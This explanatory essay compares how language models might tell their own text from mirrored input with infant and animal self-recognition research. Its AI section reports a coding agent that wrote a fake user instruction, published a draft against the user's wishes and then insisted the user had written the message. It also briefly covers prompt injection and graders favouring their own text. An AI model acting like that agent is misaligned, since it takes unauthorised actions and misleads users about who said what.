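# Testing whether language models distinguish their own outputs from mirrored user input

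## What does it mean for a model to tell its own words from a copy of them?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers have begun to ask whether such a program can tell its own text from text that came from elsewhere. Some of them borrow ideas from older work on animals and infants, who must similarly tell the sights and sounds they cause from those they don't. For a language model, a simple version of the problem arises when a user sends the model's own words back to it.

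Suppose a user asks a chat assistant how to keep basil alive on a windowsill. The model answers, "Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, and pinch off the flower buds." The user pastes that sentence back into the chat and sends it without quotation marks or comment. The model might point out that the user has repeated its advice, or it might reply, "Great tips! I'd turn the pot every few days too," as if the tips were the user's own. The pasted sentence is mirrored input, a user message that repeats, exactly or in paraphrase, what the model has just written. The first reply looks more self-aware than the second, but a model could arrive at it in several different ways.

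### What the model receives

A language model receives a chat as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and pieces of words. *Chat templates*, a Hugging Face guide for programmers, describes how software turns a conversation into this sequence. The software inserts role labels, special markers that assign each message to the user, the assistant (the model) or the system (usually the developer's instructions at the top). The model's context is all the tokens available to it when it produces the next one. In the basil chat, the context holds the user's question, the model's answer, the pasted copy and a final marker that opens the assistant's next turn.

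Two models built from the same base model can use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may carry on writing the user's message, because it is still continuing a text underneath the chat format. The basil sentence now appears twice in the context with the same wording, and the two copies differ only in their position and the label in front of them.

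The software around the model adds the labels, and it can put any text under any label. According to *Create a Message*, Anthropic's reference page for programmers who use its Claude models, the programmer's software normally sends the earlier turns of the conversation with each new request, including the turns labelled as the assistant's. A programmer could replace the basil answer with "Basil thrives in the dark" and send that to the model under the assistant label.

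In a prefill, someone other than the model writes the beginning of the assistant's current turn, and the model continues as if it had written that beginning itself. In Anthropic's example, the user asks a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun and the programmer supplies the words "The best answer is (", so the model only has to add a letter. Some Claude models no longer accept prefills and return an error.

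Researchers call text on-policy if the model generated it in the situation at hand, and off-policy otherwise. (In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule a system uses to pick its next action, which for a language model is its next token.) The original basil answer is on-policy. The user's question is off-policy, and so is a prefill or a sentence that a programmer inserted under the assistant label. The same text can be on-policy in one context and off-policy in another. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) takes the opening "Haggis is" from a model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, and places it under a request to think of any food. The paper counts the opening as on-policy under the first request and off-policy under the second, where the model might have picked pizza on its own. The pasted basil sentence is similarly hard to classify, because the model chose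 those words but did not choose them as a user message.

### Four abilities

A model that handles the pasted sentence well may be doing any of four things, or several at once.

The model may be detecting that the newest message repeats an earlier one, or it may be using the assistant label on the earlier message to infer that the assistant wrote it first. A dozen lines of code could do both. The program would store the conversation as a list of labeled messages and compare the pasted sentence with each one. When it found a match labeled "assistant", it would print "You have just repeated my advice." It would produce this impressive reply without any information about basil, style or itself. If the user had paraphrased the advice, the program would need a looser comparison, such as a count of shared words, and would make more mistakes, but it still wouldn't need anything resembling self-recognition.

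The program also has a weakness: its output would be exactly the same if a programmer had written the basil answer by hand and filed it under the assistant label. A model that relies on labels has the same weakness, and some experiments deliberately use it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed one text under the assistant, user and system labels in turn and measured what changed. The model need not have written the text under the assistant label. They reason that a deployed model has no other record of what it wrote, so it has to rely on the source that the conversation assigns. Attributing messages by label, which is trivial for a short program, is not trivial for models. When Li and colleagues asked 25 openly available models who had written an earlier message, only seven claimed messages under their own label clearly more often than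 messages under other labels.

Authorship recognition, by contrast, means judging from content or style that a text is one's own, without a label or record of who wrote it. To test for it with the basil sentence, an experimenter would have to mix the sentence with basil advice from other models and from people, then ask the model in a fresh context which one it wrote. The short program would fail this test because it has no earlier copy to match and no label to look up. But *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct distinguishes its own text from that of people and other models with very high accuracy, often from just a sentence or two. The basil sentence might still be a poor test item, since many models would write something nearly identical. A statistical classifier trained on enough samples of each model's writing could probably also recognize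 a model's text, so success would show little more than that the model has the relevant information about its own style.

The original paste can't test authorship recognition because the first copy is still in the context with its label attached. A model that answers correctly may have relied only on that labeled copy.

The last ability is detecting contingency, the degree to which an event depends on one's own action. Suppose the user keeps pasting the model's words back. If the model writes a sentence about compost, it receives the same sentence, so what it receives depends entirely on what it writes. A model could check this by writing a phrase that would be unexpected in a conversation about herbs, such as "purple anvil", and seeing whether it returns. Psychologists call contingency perfect when an event follows every action immediately and never occurs without one, as with a mirror image.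 Experiments on how infants separate their own movements from other people's depend largely on this ability.

Contingency and repetition can each occur without the other. If a user answers every message with the number of words in it, the user's messages depend completely on the model's but never repeat them. Repetition without contingency is possible if the model always picks its most likely next token, so that it gives the same basil answer each time. An experimenter could record that answer on Monday and have a script send it on Tuesday, whatever the model writes that day. The copy would match perfectly, and the script would be exposed only if the model's output changed and the old answer still arrived. A single pasted message is therefore very weak evidence of contingency. To test for it, someone has to vary what the model writes and see whether the input changes in response.

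### Mirrors and voices

The best-known test of self-recognition in animals uses a mirror. *Self-Recognition in Primates* (Gallup, 1977) describes the version Gallup first published in 1970. He gave young wild-born chimpanzees 10 days alone with a full-length mirror. At first they bobbed, vocalised and threatened, as they would with a strange chimpanzee. After two or three days they began using the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see and to pick food from their teeth. Gallup then anaesthetised them and painted a red, odourless dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. When they woke, he counted how often they touched the marks, first without the mirror and then with it. Touches rose more than 25-fold when the mirror was back. Chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror before ignored the same marks. Amsterdam introduced an infant version in 1972,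 in which an adult puts rouge on the child's nose. *The Mirror Test* (Gallup, Anderson and Shillito) reports that some infants use the reflection to investigate the mark at around 18 months, and most do by the age of two.

Pasting a model's words back to it resembles the mirror test on the surface but removes most of what makes that test difficult. A chimpanzee at its first mirror has no labels and, as Gallup points out, has never seen its own face, so it can't match the reflection against a remembered one. It does have contingency, since the image moves whenever the animal moves. The model in the basil chat is better off in one respect, because it has a labelled copy of its sentence a few lines up.

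Animals also have a much more basic way of marking what they cause themselves. When the nervous system issues a command to move, it sends a related signal, called corollary discharge, to the areas that process sensation so that they can anticipate the result. *A primer on corollary discharges* (Whitford and Ford, 2026) gives the example of the cricket, in which a single nerve cell dampens the hearing system while the insect chirps. In human studies, researchers record volunteers' brain activity while they repeatedly say a syllable such as "ah" and again while they listen to a recording of it minutes later. The auditory cortex responds less to the live voice than to the recording. If the researchers distort the live sound, the response is stronger again, which suggests that the signal carries a fairly precise prediction of what the voice should sound like. In the models Whitford and Ford describe,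 the brain compares the prediction with the sound, and a match both dampens the response and tags the sound as self-produced. The dampening depends on the listener producing the sound at that moment, so recognizing their own voice on a recording isn't enough to cause it.

Li and colleagues treat corollary discharge and the mirror test as two levels of one capacity, noting that nearly all animals have corollary discharge while most species fail the mirror test. It is an open question how far either applies to language models. A model computes a probability for each possible next token before that token arrives, so it has a prediction to compare with the input, and G. and Lindsey found an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest token was. But the pasted basil sentence would also soon stop being surprising, because after the first few words the earlier copy in the context makes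 the rest easy to predict. Low surprise alone therefore can't show whether the model is writing a sentence or reading it back.

### Graders and agents

The distinction matters in practice because models now read a lot of text that they may have written. Developers routinely use models to grade models' answers, which can include the grader's own. Those answers are usually unlabelled, so the relevant ability is authorship recognition. Several studies have found that model graders favour their own text.

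An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. Its context mixes its own earlier messages with user requests, web pages, files and program output. A model that misidentifies the source of a text may follow an instruction hidden in a document as if its user had given it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

A model can also follow an instruction it wrote itself as if the user had written it. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking Anthropic's coding agent for the five worst typos in a draft article. The agent listed them, wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and then published the draft with the typos in it. When asked about this, the agent insisted that Dwyer had written the message.

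Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, initially blamed the software around the model for labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model correctly read a false label and could have caught the error only by recognizing its own writing. Other people then reported similar mix-ups with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation had nearly filled the available context. This points to the models, which may have written a plausible user message and then lost track of its source. The two faults would need different fixes, although the transcript looks the same to the user in either case.

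One repair relies on a record instead of the model's judgement. A Claude model produces encrypted blocks of reasoning before it answers. When a developer sends one back, Anthropic's software now checks that the instructions, tools and messages around it are the same as when the model produced it, and rejects the request if they aren't. However, a developer who has altered the conversation can choose to have the reasoning blocks dropped. The request then goes through, and the model reads the altered conversation as its context.

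## How do infants tell movement they cause from movement they do not?

Without labels or records, a young infant could still use timing to tell which events it causes, since some events follow its movements and others don't. Around 1970, psychologists began to test whether infants notice this difference by building toys that reacted to them. One of them, John S. Watson, hung a toy above the cribs of two-month-olds and had it react whenever they moved their heads. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors* (Tauzin and Gergely, 2021) reports that the infants began to move their heads significantly more often, and that they smiled and cooed at the toy.

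A lively toy might make any baby wriggle and smile, so Watson added a yoked control, in which one subject receives a replay of the events another subject produced. For example, if one infant's head movements set the toy going 30 times in ten minutes, the experimenter runs the toy 30 times, at the same moments, above a second infant whose head movements have no effect on it. Both infants see the same amount of movement, but only the first controls it. In Watson's study, the infants in the yoked group did not react in a comparable way, so seeing the toy move can't explain the extra head movements or the smiles.

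In *Response-contingent stimulation as a treatment for developmental failure in infancy*, Watson, Hayes and Vietze gave a mobile to an eight-month-old girl whose development was closer to that of a six-week-old. She learned to turn it by kicking a pressure-sensitive pillow, and around the same time she smiled for the first time, both at the mobile and at her mother. But the study had no yoked partner, an infant who sees the same movement without controlling it, so the extra stimulation alone might have made her smile.

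### Two proportions

The link between an action and an event can fail in two ways. The toy may stay still after the infant moves, or it may move when the infant has done nothing. Watson therefore described contingency with two proportions, which Stoytchev (2011), in *Self-detection in robots*, later built into a program for a robot arm:

- How often the event follows the action: the number of events that follow an action in time, divided by the number of actions.
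- How often the action precedes the event: the same number, divided by the number of events.

"In time" means within a fixed window. Suppose an infant kicks 20 times in 100 seconds, and an observer counts a movement as following a kick if it begins within two seconds of the kick. The infant might be watching its own legs in a mirror, an adult who responds to its kicks, or another infant who happens to be kicking nearby.

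| What the infant watches | Kicks followed by a movement | Movements preceded by a kick |
|---|---|---|
| Its own legs in a mirror | 20 of 20 (1.00) | 20 of 20 (1.00) |
| A responsive adult | 14 of 20 (0.70) | 14 of 18 (0.78) |
| Another infant's legs | 8 of 20 (0.40) | 8 of 20 (0.40) |

The adult misses six of the kicks and also acts four times unprompted. The other infant pays no attention to the kicks, yet both of its proportions are well above zero. If the 20 two-second windows don't overlap, they cover 40 of the 100 seconds, so about 40% of movements made at random moments will fall within one. A proportion of 0.40 therefore indicates no contingency in this example. About seven of the adult's 18 actions would have matched a kick by chance, but 14 did.

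One proportion would not be enough to tell whether kicks cause the movement. If a motor jiggles a mobile every two seconds, movement will follow all 20 kicks, so the first proportion, kicks followed by movement, is 1.00. But only about 20 of the mobile's 50 movements come after a kick, so the second proportion, movements preceded by a kick, is about 0.40. A toy with a loose wire might move after only five of the 20 kicks and otherwise hang still, which gives 0.25 on the first proportion and 1.00 on the second.

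Stoytchev's robot used these two proportions to distinguish its own arm from another robot's, without any understanding of bodies. The arm made random movements for about 45 minutes while a camera tracked six coloured markers on it and six more on a second, independently moving robot that Stoytchev had edited into the picture. The program classed a marker as "self" if both proportions were above 0.75. Both were above 0.9 for every marker on the robot's own arm, and neither was above 0.23 for any marker on the other robot.

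The robot also had a problem that matters for infants. Its shoulder moved in response to only four of the seven possible combinations of joint commands, so the shoulder markers at first looked too unreliable to be part of the robot's body. Stoytchev solved this by counting each type of command separately. A part of one's own body can look imperfectly contingent on one's actions if the count includes actions that don't move it.

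The other problem was a second robot that Stoytchev edited in, which repeated every movement of the first one 0.66 seconds later. Such a copycat follows every action and never moves without one, so with a generous time window it scores 1.00 on both measures, just as a mirror image does. Only its extra delay distinguishes it, so the program needs an estimate beforehand of how long the first robot's own movements take to appear. When the program had to learn this delay with the copycat in view, it arrived at 1.36 seconds, between the robot's own delay of about one second and the copycat's 1.7. Stoytchev did not consider this a serious fault, because humans and animals never encounter anything that copies them exactly for long. But users can copy and paste a language model's output back to it.

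### Two screens

Bahrick and Watson (1985), in *Detection of Intermodal Proprioceptive-Visual Contingency as a Potential Basis of Self-Perception*, suggested that infants might take perfect contingency as a sign that a movement is their own and imperfect contingency as a sign that it comes from elsewhere. A mirror or live video of an infant's legs matches the kicks in timing, direction and force. A crib mobile tied to the infant's ankle with a ribbon matches them only partly, because it swings further when the infant kicks harder but keeps its own rhythm.

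Researchers had already shown infants live and recorded video of themselves. In 1974 Papousek and Papousek found that five-month-olds looked longer at the recording. This result is hard to interpret because the infants may have reacted to the eyes. In a live image, the eyes meet the infant's whenever the infant looks at them, so the infant never sees them move, while the eyes in a recording wander. Papousek and Papousek tried to separate eye contact from contingency (whether the image moves when the infant does) and still found that contingency had the clearest effect. The recording might also have been more interesting simply because the infant kicked and waved more on the day it was made than on the day of the test.

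Bahrick and Watson avoided the first problem by filming infants from the waist down. In their first experiment, 20 five-month-olds each spent four minutes facing two side-by-side television screens about 76 centimetres away. One screen showed the infant's own legs live, and the other showed a recording of another infant's legs. The camera was upside down and roughly level with the infant's head, so the feet pointed up the screen, as they do when an infant looks down at them. All the infants wore bright yellow booties and sat on a blue cloth, which made their feet easy to see and different infants' legs look similar. An observer who did not know which screen was live pressed buttons to record where the infant was looking.

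Bahrick and Watson yoked the recordings by saving each infant's live image and showing it to the next infant as the film of a peer. Almost every film therefore appeared once as a live image and once as a recording, so across the whole group the two screens showed the same amount of kicking. The screens differed in whether the kicking depended on the infant who was watching.

Infants who could not tell the screens apart should have divided their time about equally. But the infants in the study spent .65 of their looking time on the other infant's legs, and 16 of the 20 looked at that screen more than at their own. The figure was already .66 in the first minute, so they detected the difference quickly. They preferred the display they did not control, but a consistent preference for either screen would show that they could tell the two apart.

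### Why the legs had to be hidden

These infants could still see their own legs, so an infant could look down, see a foot go up, and then see a foot go up on one of the screens. The infant could compare these two sights without any information about its own actions. A stranger who could see the legs and both screens could work out which screen was live in the same way.

In their second experiment, Bahrick and Watson tested another 20 five-month-olds, using a large bib fastened from each infant's neck to a wooden tray to hide everything below the waist. The result barely changed. The infants spent 66% of their looking time on the other infant's legs, and 17 of the 20 looked mostly at those legs.

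The bib is the most important control in the paper. It hides the infant's legs, so a stranger has nothing to compare with the screens, but the infant can still feel its legs move through proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement that comes from muscles and joints. The infants must have matched what they saw with what they felt, which nobody else in the room could feel. A language model whose earlier answer is still in its context is more like an infant without a bib, because it can compare two visible copies, as could anyone reading the transcript.

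The bib experiment doesn't show exactly what the infants matched with the picture on the screen. Bahrick and Watson used "proprioception" for both the sensations from a moving leg and the nerve signals that make it move. An infant might have compared the picture with the feeling of the kick or with the command to kick. The second would be closer to corollary discharge.

Even with the bib, the infants might have recognised their own clothes, the shape of their legs or their style of kicking, because the booties did not hide everything. This seemed unlikely at five months, long before infants begin to pass the mirror test, but the third experiment tested it. Another 20 five-month-olds, again wearing the bib, saw their own legs on both screens, one live and the other in a recording made a few minutes earlier in the same clothes. Recognising themselves could not help them tell the screens apart,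 because both showed the same infant. The infants still spent 69% of their looking time on the recording, and 18 of the 20 preferred it.

To control for recognition, the third experiment replaced the yoked films with a recording of the same infant. An infant might have kicked more in one session than in the other, and Bahrick and Watson had only casual observation to suggest otherwise. The infants had also watched live video of their legs throughout the recording session, so they may have been tired of it by the time of the test. But they could only tire of the live image in particular if they could tell it from a recording. Together, the experiments make up for each other's weaknesses reasonably well. The yoked films control for the amount of movement, the bib for visual comparison, and the recording of the same infant for recognition. Across all three experiments, 51 of the 60 infants preferred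 the screen they did not control.

### From perfect to imperfect contingency

Bahrick and Watson suggested that infants preferred to watch someone else's legs because the live image of their own was boring, showing them nothing they couldn't already feel. If so, infants at some earlier age might still be learning how their movements relate to what they see, and prefer the live image. To test this, the researchers repeated the second experiment, including the bib, with 29 three-month-olds.

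On average these infants showed no preference, spending .47 of their looking time on the other infant's legs, but few divided their time evenly. Fourteen spent less than .40 of it on the other infant, 12 spent more than .60, and only three were in between. Their scores were significantly more extreme than those of the five-month-olds in the second experiment. Bahrick and Watson thought that three months might be a transitional age, when some infants are still absorbed in their own movements and others are already more interested in someone else's.

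The split could also come from individual side preferences. If some infants looked mostly at the left screen and others mostly at the right, whatever the screens showed, the scores would spread out in the same way. Bahrick and Watson acknowledged this possibility, and their test for an overall side preference can't exclude it, since opposite preferences would cancel out.

The idea of a transition fitted a theory that Watson had been developing since the 1970s. When an infant smiles, its mother may smile back, speak, come closer or not respond at all. Watson proposed that infants form their first concept of a social being from this kind of high but imperfect contingency. Gergely and Watson (1999), in *Early social-emotional development*, turned this into a hypothesis about how infants change with age. As *The obscure object of desire* (2001) summarises it, infants are born with a mechanism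 for detecting contingency, which at first directs them to events that depend perfectly on their own actions and so helps them learn what belongs to their bodies. At about three months the mechanism switches, and infants begin to prefer events that depend strongly but not perfectly on their actions, which directs their attention to other people.

In the invented example, the hypothesis predicts that a two-month-old should prefer the mirror and a five-month-old the responsive adult. The Bahrick and Watson experiments never offered infants that choice. The alternative to the live image was always a recording, which, like the other infant's legs in the example, matches the viewer's movements only by chance. Five-month-olds who lose interest in anything they fully control would therefore have behaved the same way as five-month-olds looking for a social partner. In *Detection of self* (1994),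 a chapter that Stoytchev quotes, Watson argued that perfect contingency points to a source in the body and imperfect contingency to a source outside it. He considered events with no contingency ambiguous and did not treat them as a sign of another person.

*The obscure object of desire* also suggests that autism arises when a genetic defect prevents the switch. It describes a preliminary experiment in which children with autism and other children could choose between perfect contingency and a close but imperfect imitation, and reports that the results support the idea. Even if the two groups do differ, the difference is indirect evidence at best, because it could have many causes and can't show that typical infants change their preference at three months.

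Tauzin and Gergely came closer to testing whether intermediate contingency is special, though the infants did not control the events. Ten-month-olds watched animations of two unfamiliar objects taking turns to make short sequences of tones or Morse code beeps. In one condition, each object repeated the other's sequence exactly, so A–B–C was followed by A–B–C. In another, each object kept part of the other's sequence and changed the rest, as in A–D–E. In a third, the object replied with a random sequence. One of the objects then turned towards one of two items on either side, and the researchers measured whether the infants looked the same way, as they might with a person.

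The infants did so only after the partly predictable exchanges. Tauzin and Gergely conclude that infants take a medium degree of dependence as a sign of an agent, and both exact copying and randomness as signs that there isn't one. The result fits what Gergely and Watson expected of older infants, and the study included the middle condition that the leg experiments lacked. But these infants watched an exchange between two other parties. Infants who are copied themselves don't always react as the hypothesis suggests.

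### Direction and partial matches

Infants must do more than count how often one event follows another. If a live video of an infant's legs swaps left and right, a kick to the left appears as a kick to the right. The image still moves every time the infant moves and at no other time, so both proportions are 1.00, and a program that only counted would accept it as a perfect match. *Newborn Body Perception* (Filippetti, Orioli and colleagues, 2015) cites experiments by Rochat and Morgan and by Schmuckler in which infants noticed such differences, from the age of three months in Rochat and Morgan's case. If infants of that age can detect a leg that moves in the wrong direction, the even average of the three-month-olds behind the bib probably doesn't mean that they couldn't tell the two screens apart.

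Schmuckler and Fairhall (2001), in *Visual‐Proprioceptive Intermodal Perception Using Point Light Displays*, showed five- and seven-month-olds moving points of light in place of legs, which removed nearly everything from the image except movement. Each of the three experiments tested 48 infants. When the lights marked the joints and the picture matched the infant's own view of its legs, both age groups connected what they saw with what they felt. When the lights were off the joints, the seven-month-olds still made the connection, and the five-month-olds possibly did. When the picture was also upside down, as an observer facing the infant would see it, neither age group did. The lights still moved in time with the infants' legs, so timing alone was not enough for them to make the connection. Flom and Bahrick, whose work Stoytchev describes, likewise found that five-month-olds could distinguish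 their own leg movements from another infant's when they could see only luminous dots from their socks.

Five-month-olds can tell movement they cause from movement they do not, even when what they see matches their own movement imperfectly. Schmuckler and Jewell (2007) showed this in *Infants' visual‐proprioceptive intermodal perception with imperfect contingency information*. They attached a fluorescent mobile directly to infants' legs, and the infants saw the mobile move instead of their legs. A mobile doesn't look like a leg, and it lags and wobbles, so the match was imperfect in both space and time. The infants still distinguished movement they had produced from movement produced by another child. They stopped doing so when the researchers attached the mobile indirectly, which removed the spatial match and loosened the timing further.

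This complicates the division in which perfect contingency means "me" and imperfect contingency means "someone else". The mobile was imperfectly contingent, but its movement came from the infant's own leg. The failure with the indirect attachment is also hard to attribute to a single cause, because the spatial and temporal match both got worse. Nor does it mean that infants can't detect looser connections. Watson's two-month-olds learned to control a toy whose movement did not match that of their heads in shape or direction, but he measured whether they moved more, not which of two displays they preferred to watch. Infants may be able to learn that they control something without picking it out on a screen.

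### Touch at birth

If sensitivity to one's own body depends on learning how actions and sights go together, newborns should have very little of it. *Body Perception in Newborns* (Filippetti, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) tested this with touch, because newborns are difficult to test with leg movements. The study included 40 babies between 12 and 103 hours old at a hospital in Monfalcone, Italy. Each baby watched a video of a five-month-old's face being stroked on the cheek with a paintbrush every ten seconds. An experimenter standing behind the baby stroked the baby's cheek with a similar brush, either at the same moment or five seconds out of step. Because babies this young can get stuck looking at one side, the researchers showed the same video on both halves of the screen and measured the baby's total looking time.

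Twenty of the babies saw the face the right way up. They looked for an average of 54.5 seconds in the 90-second trial when the strokes matched, and 39.3 seconds when they didn't. The other 20 saw the same video upside down, and for them the timing made no significant difference (40.8 seconds against 46.4). The inverted face controls for a general liking for things that happen together. The brush and the timing were the same for both groups, but the babies preferred the match only when the face was upright and so could correspond to their own. Another 20 babies dropped out, half of them because they were too fussy. Dropout is common at this age, but it means the results come from a rather select group.

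The 2015 experiment tested whether newborns also notice where the touch lands, by varying the place while keeping the seen and felt strokes synchronized. Twenty babies between 12 and 94 hours old watched a face being stroked on the cheek or forehead while they felt a brush on either the same part of their own face or the other one. They looked at the screen for 47% of the trial when the places matched and 35% when they didn't, a difference of 0.70 standard deviations.

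The babies caused none of the movement in either experiment. Each baby lay passively in someone's lap, and the brush followed a schedule that didn't depend on what the baby did. The newborns detected a match between what they felt and what they saw. This ability may well be a foundation for noticing their own actions later, but a completely passive observer who felt the same touch would have the same match available.

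The newborns also looked longer at the match, while Bahrick and Watson's five-month-olds looked longer at the mismatch. The switch hypothesis would predict this difference, because the newborns were under three months old. Filippetti, Orioli and colleagues suggested instead that touch draws attention to one's own body in a way that seeing and feeling a movement may not. An experiment by Zmyj and colleagues favours their explanation. Infants of seven and ten months, well past the supposed switch, felt strokes on their own legs while they watched a brush stroke a doll's legs, and they too preferred matching strokes.

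## How do infants respond to someone who copies them?

When a user pastes a model's sentence back to it, the words are the model's own, but someone else has sent them. This is closer to an adult copying an infant than to a mirror, because a reflection has no second person behind it. If a baby bangs a cup three times and an adult across the table then does the same with an identical cup, the movements match, but the adult made the second set and could have done something else. The baby can also see that the adult is another person, much as a model has access to the user label on the pasted sentence.

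An adult who copies an infant reacts a little late and misses some movements, so the copying is highly but not perfectly contingent on the infant's actions. It also matches their form. Infants who treat a mimic differently may therefore be reacting to the adult's face, the timing, or the match in form, and psychologists needed several experiments to separate these explanations.

### The infant's own image or a mimic's

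In *Who's in the Mirror*, Rochat and Striano (2002) placed 96 infants aged four or nine months in front of a live video image of either themselves or an experimenter who mimicked them. The image responded immediately for some infants and two seconds late for others. After one minute the image froze for a minute, and then the live video resumed for a final minute.

Infants of both ages reacted differently to the mimic and to themselves, generally looking and smiling more at the mimic and holding their first look for longer. The age groups differed when the image froze, with nine-month-olds making markedly more social initiatives (attempts to get a reaction) toward the mimic than toward their own image. This fits an earlier finding, described in *Perceived self in infancy* (Rochat and Striano, 2000), that by seven months infants deliberately try to re-engage an adult who has been playing happily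 with them and suddenly goes still.

The delay was a sensible addition because it makes it harder for infants to tell their own image from a mimic by timing alone. An infant's own image normally moves at the same time as the infant, while a mimic always lags. But Rochat and Striano emphasise the differences between the infant and the mimic, rather than those between immediate and delayed images.

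They concluded that infants can tell themselves from others in a mirror-like image long before they pass the mirror test. That seems right, but the infants may not have noticed that anyone was copying them. The mimic had a different face, and infants know their own faces early. Bahrick, Moss and Fadil (1996), in *Development of visual self recognition in infancy*, showed infants films of their own face beside films of another infant's. By three months, the infants could tell the faces apart and preferred to look at the other infant. Most of them had looked in a mirror at least once a day, which is probably how they knew what they looked like.

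A four-month-old in Rochat and Striano's experiment could have smiled at the adult who copied it because the adult's face was new. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to compare infants' responses to the mimic with their responses to another adult who does not copy them.

### Two adults, one of them copying

Meltzoff (1990), in *Foundations for Developing a Concept of Self*, studied how 14-month-olds respond to being copied. He wanted to test whether infants recognise their own movements without showing them their own features, because people can recognise one without the other. Adults, for example, easily recognise their own moving hand, even in a glove, but are surprisingly bad at picking it out from photographs of hands.

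In his first experiment, each of 28 infants sat across a table from two adults, and all three had identical toys. One adult immediately copied whatever the infant did with the toy, while the other held hers loosely and sat still. Each infant had seven 45-second trials, with a different toy in each. Scorers then watched videos that showed only the infant, so they did not know which adult was copying.

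The 14-month-olds looked longer at the adult who copied them and smiled at that adult more. They also directed significantly more of what psychologists call testing behaviour at that adult, changing their own actions to see whether the adult would follow. An infant might stare at the adult while slowly making a movement, then speed up, then suddenly stop. Meltzoff compares this to the comedy scene in which Harpo Marx makes odd, abrupt movements in front of a supposed mirror to find out whether the actor playing his reflection will keep up.

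Any baby might prefer an adult who bangs toys to one who does nothing, so Meltzoff ran a second experiment with 56 infants and a yoked control. He put two television monitors behind the infant, where only the adults could see them. One showed the infant live, and the other showed a recording of the previous infant. Each adult copied one screen, so both played with the toy as a baby would, but only one copied the infant in the room. The infants again looked at, smiled at and tested the adult who was copying them more than the other adult.

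The infants could have picked out the adult who copied them from timing alone. The adult who copied the live image started and stopped when the infant did, and an infant could notice this without noticing that the actions looked the same. A test with a physical mirror can't show which cue infants use either, because a reflection matches in both timing and form.

In Meltzoff's third experiment, with another 56 infants, both adults timed their actions to the infant's equally well. He chose pairs of similar actions, such as shaking and sliding a toy, or pounding and poking with it. When the infant shook the toy, one adult shook an identical toy and the other slid one. When the infant stopped, both adults stopped. If the infant switched to sliding, the first adult began to slide and the other began to shake. When the infant did anything else, such as waving the toy, both adults sat still.

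The infant therefore had the same control over both adults, including which action each performed. The adults differed only in whether that action matched the infant's. The infants still looked and smiled more at the matching adult and tested that adult more, so 14-month-olds can detect that an adult's action matches their own in form as well as in timing.

This does not mean that the infants compared the adult's action with the feeling of their own. They could see their own hands and toys, so they could have noticed by sight that two toys were shaking while the third was sliding. Bahrick and Watson's leg experiments used a bib to block the infants' view of their own legs, but nothing blocked the view here. Touching the toy to the mouth, which was also on Meltzoff's list, is a partial exception, since infants can't see their own mouths.

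Agnetta and Rochat (2004) extended the comparison to infants of nine, 14 and 18 months, using one adult who imitated the infant and another who responded on time but with a different action. Infants showed testing behaviour toward the imitator from nine months. *Imitation recognition and its prosocial effects in 6-month old infants* (Sauciuc, Zlakowska and colleagues, 2020) criticises this kind of comparison because the adult who does not imitate responds only to certain actions. Infants may therefore prefer the imitator because they have more control over that adult. The objection doesn't apply to Meltzoff's third experiment, in which both adults ignored the same actions.

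Agnetta and Rochat also had the adults go still. The infants looked and smiled about as much at the adult who had imitated them as at the one who had only responded, and tried about as often to re-engage each of them. The nine-month-olds in the frozen minute of Rochat and Striano's experiment may therefore have appealed to the mimic because an adult had stopped playing, whether or not that adult had copied them. Seeing their own face frozen would not have prompted the same appeal.

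### Copying at six months

Evidence from younger infants is less consistent. When mothers imitated three-month-olds, some researchers found that the infants paid more attention than in ordinary play, and others found that they paid less. The infants also tended to smile less. Infants aged between six weeks and eight months showed no testing behavior when seated in front of two adults, one who imitated them and one who only responded to them. Sauciuc and colleagues suspected that infants this young could not follow two active adults at once, so they used one adult who behaved in different ways in turn.

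One study tested 16 infants of six and a half months at home. Each infant sat on its mother's lap at a table, about 50 centimetres from an experimenter, who responded to the infant in four ways for two minutes each. These included three kinds of imitation. In mirror imitation, she copied the infant's movements, expressions and sounds, using the same side of her body that a mirror image would. In contralateral imitation, she did the same with the opposite side. In bodily imitation, she copied hand and trunk movements but kept her face still and made no sound.

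The remaining condition was contingent responding. Whenever the infant acted, the experimenter responded in time with the infant's movement but with a different action. She waved and said hello, popped her lips, or tapped her face while saying a made-up word, and she changed actions about every 20 seconds so that the infant would not get bored. The infant controlled when the experimenter acted but not what she did, whereas under imitation it controlled both.

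The table gives the average number of seconds, out of 120, that the infants spent on each behaviour.

| How the experimenter responded | Looking at her | Smiling at her | Approaching her | Testing her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror imitation | 92 | 34 | 21 | 51 |
| Contralateral imitation | 90 | 27 | 20 | 42 |
| Bodily imitation, still face | 73 | 17 | 17 | 31 |
| Contingent responding | 60 | 18 | 5 | 4 |

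The infants spent far more time testing the experimenter in every imitation condition than when she responded on time without copying them. They also looked, smiled and approached more when she copied them fully. It made no significant difference whether she used the same side of her body or the opposite one, which suggests the infants did not depend on an exact spatial match.

When the experimenter copied only the infants' bodies and kept a blank face, the infants' smiling fell to about the same level as during contingent responding. They still tested the experimenter much more than during contingent responding, though they took longer to begin. Sauciuc and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern. A blank face makes an adult less pleasant to interact with, but an infant who has noticed the copying can still check whether it continues.

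To check whether contingent responding was an unusually dull comparison, Sauciuc and colleagues filmed 15 other infants of the same age playing with their mothers as usual. These infants looked at their mothers for 58 of 120 seconds and smiled for 17, almost the same as during contingent responding. Copying therefore held infants' attention better than ordinary play did.

The testing figures need more caution, because part of the gap could come from the scoring. Sauciuc and colleagues counted several behaviours as testing, including repeating an action at least four times and varying it, for example by speeding up or switching arms. They also counted alternating between actions "in response to being imitated", a definition that hardly allows for the behaviour when nobody is imitating.

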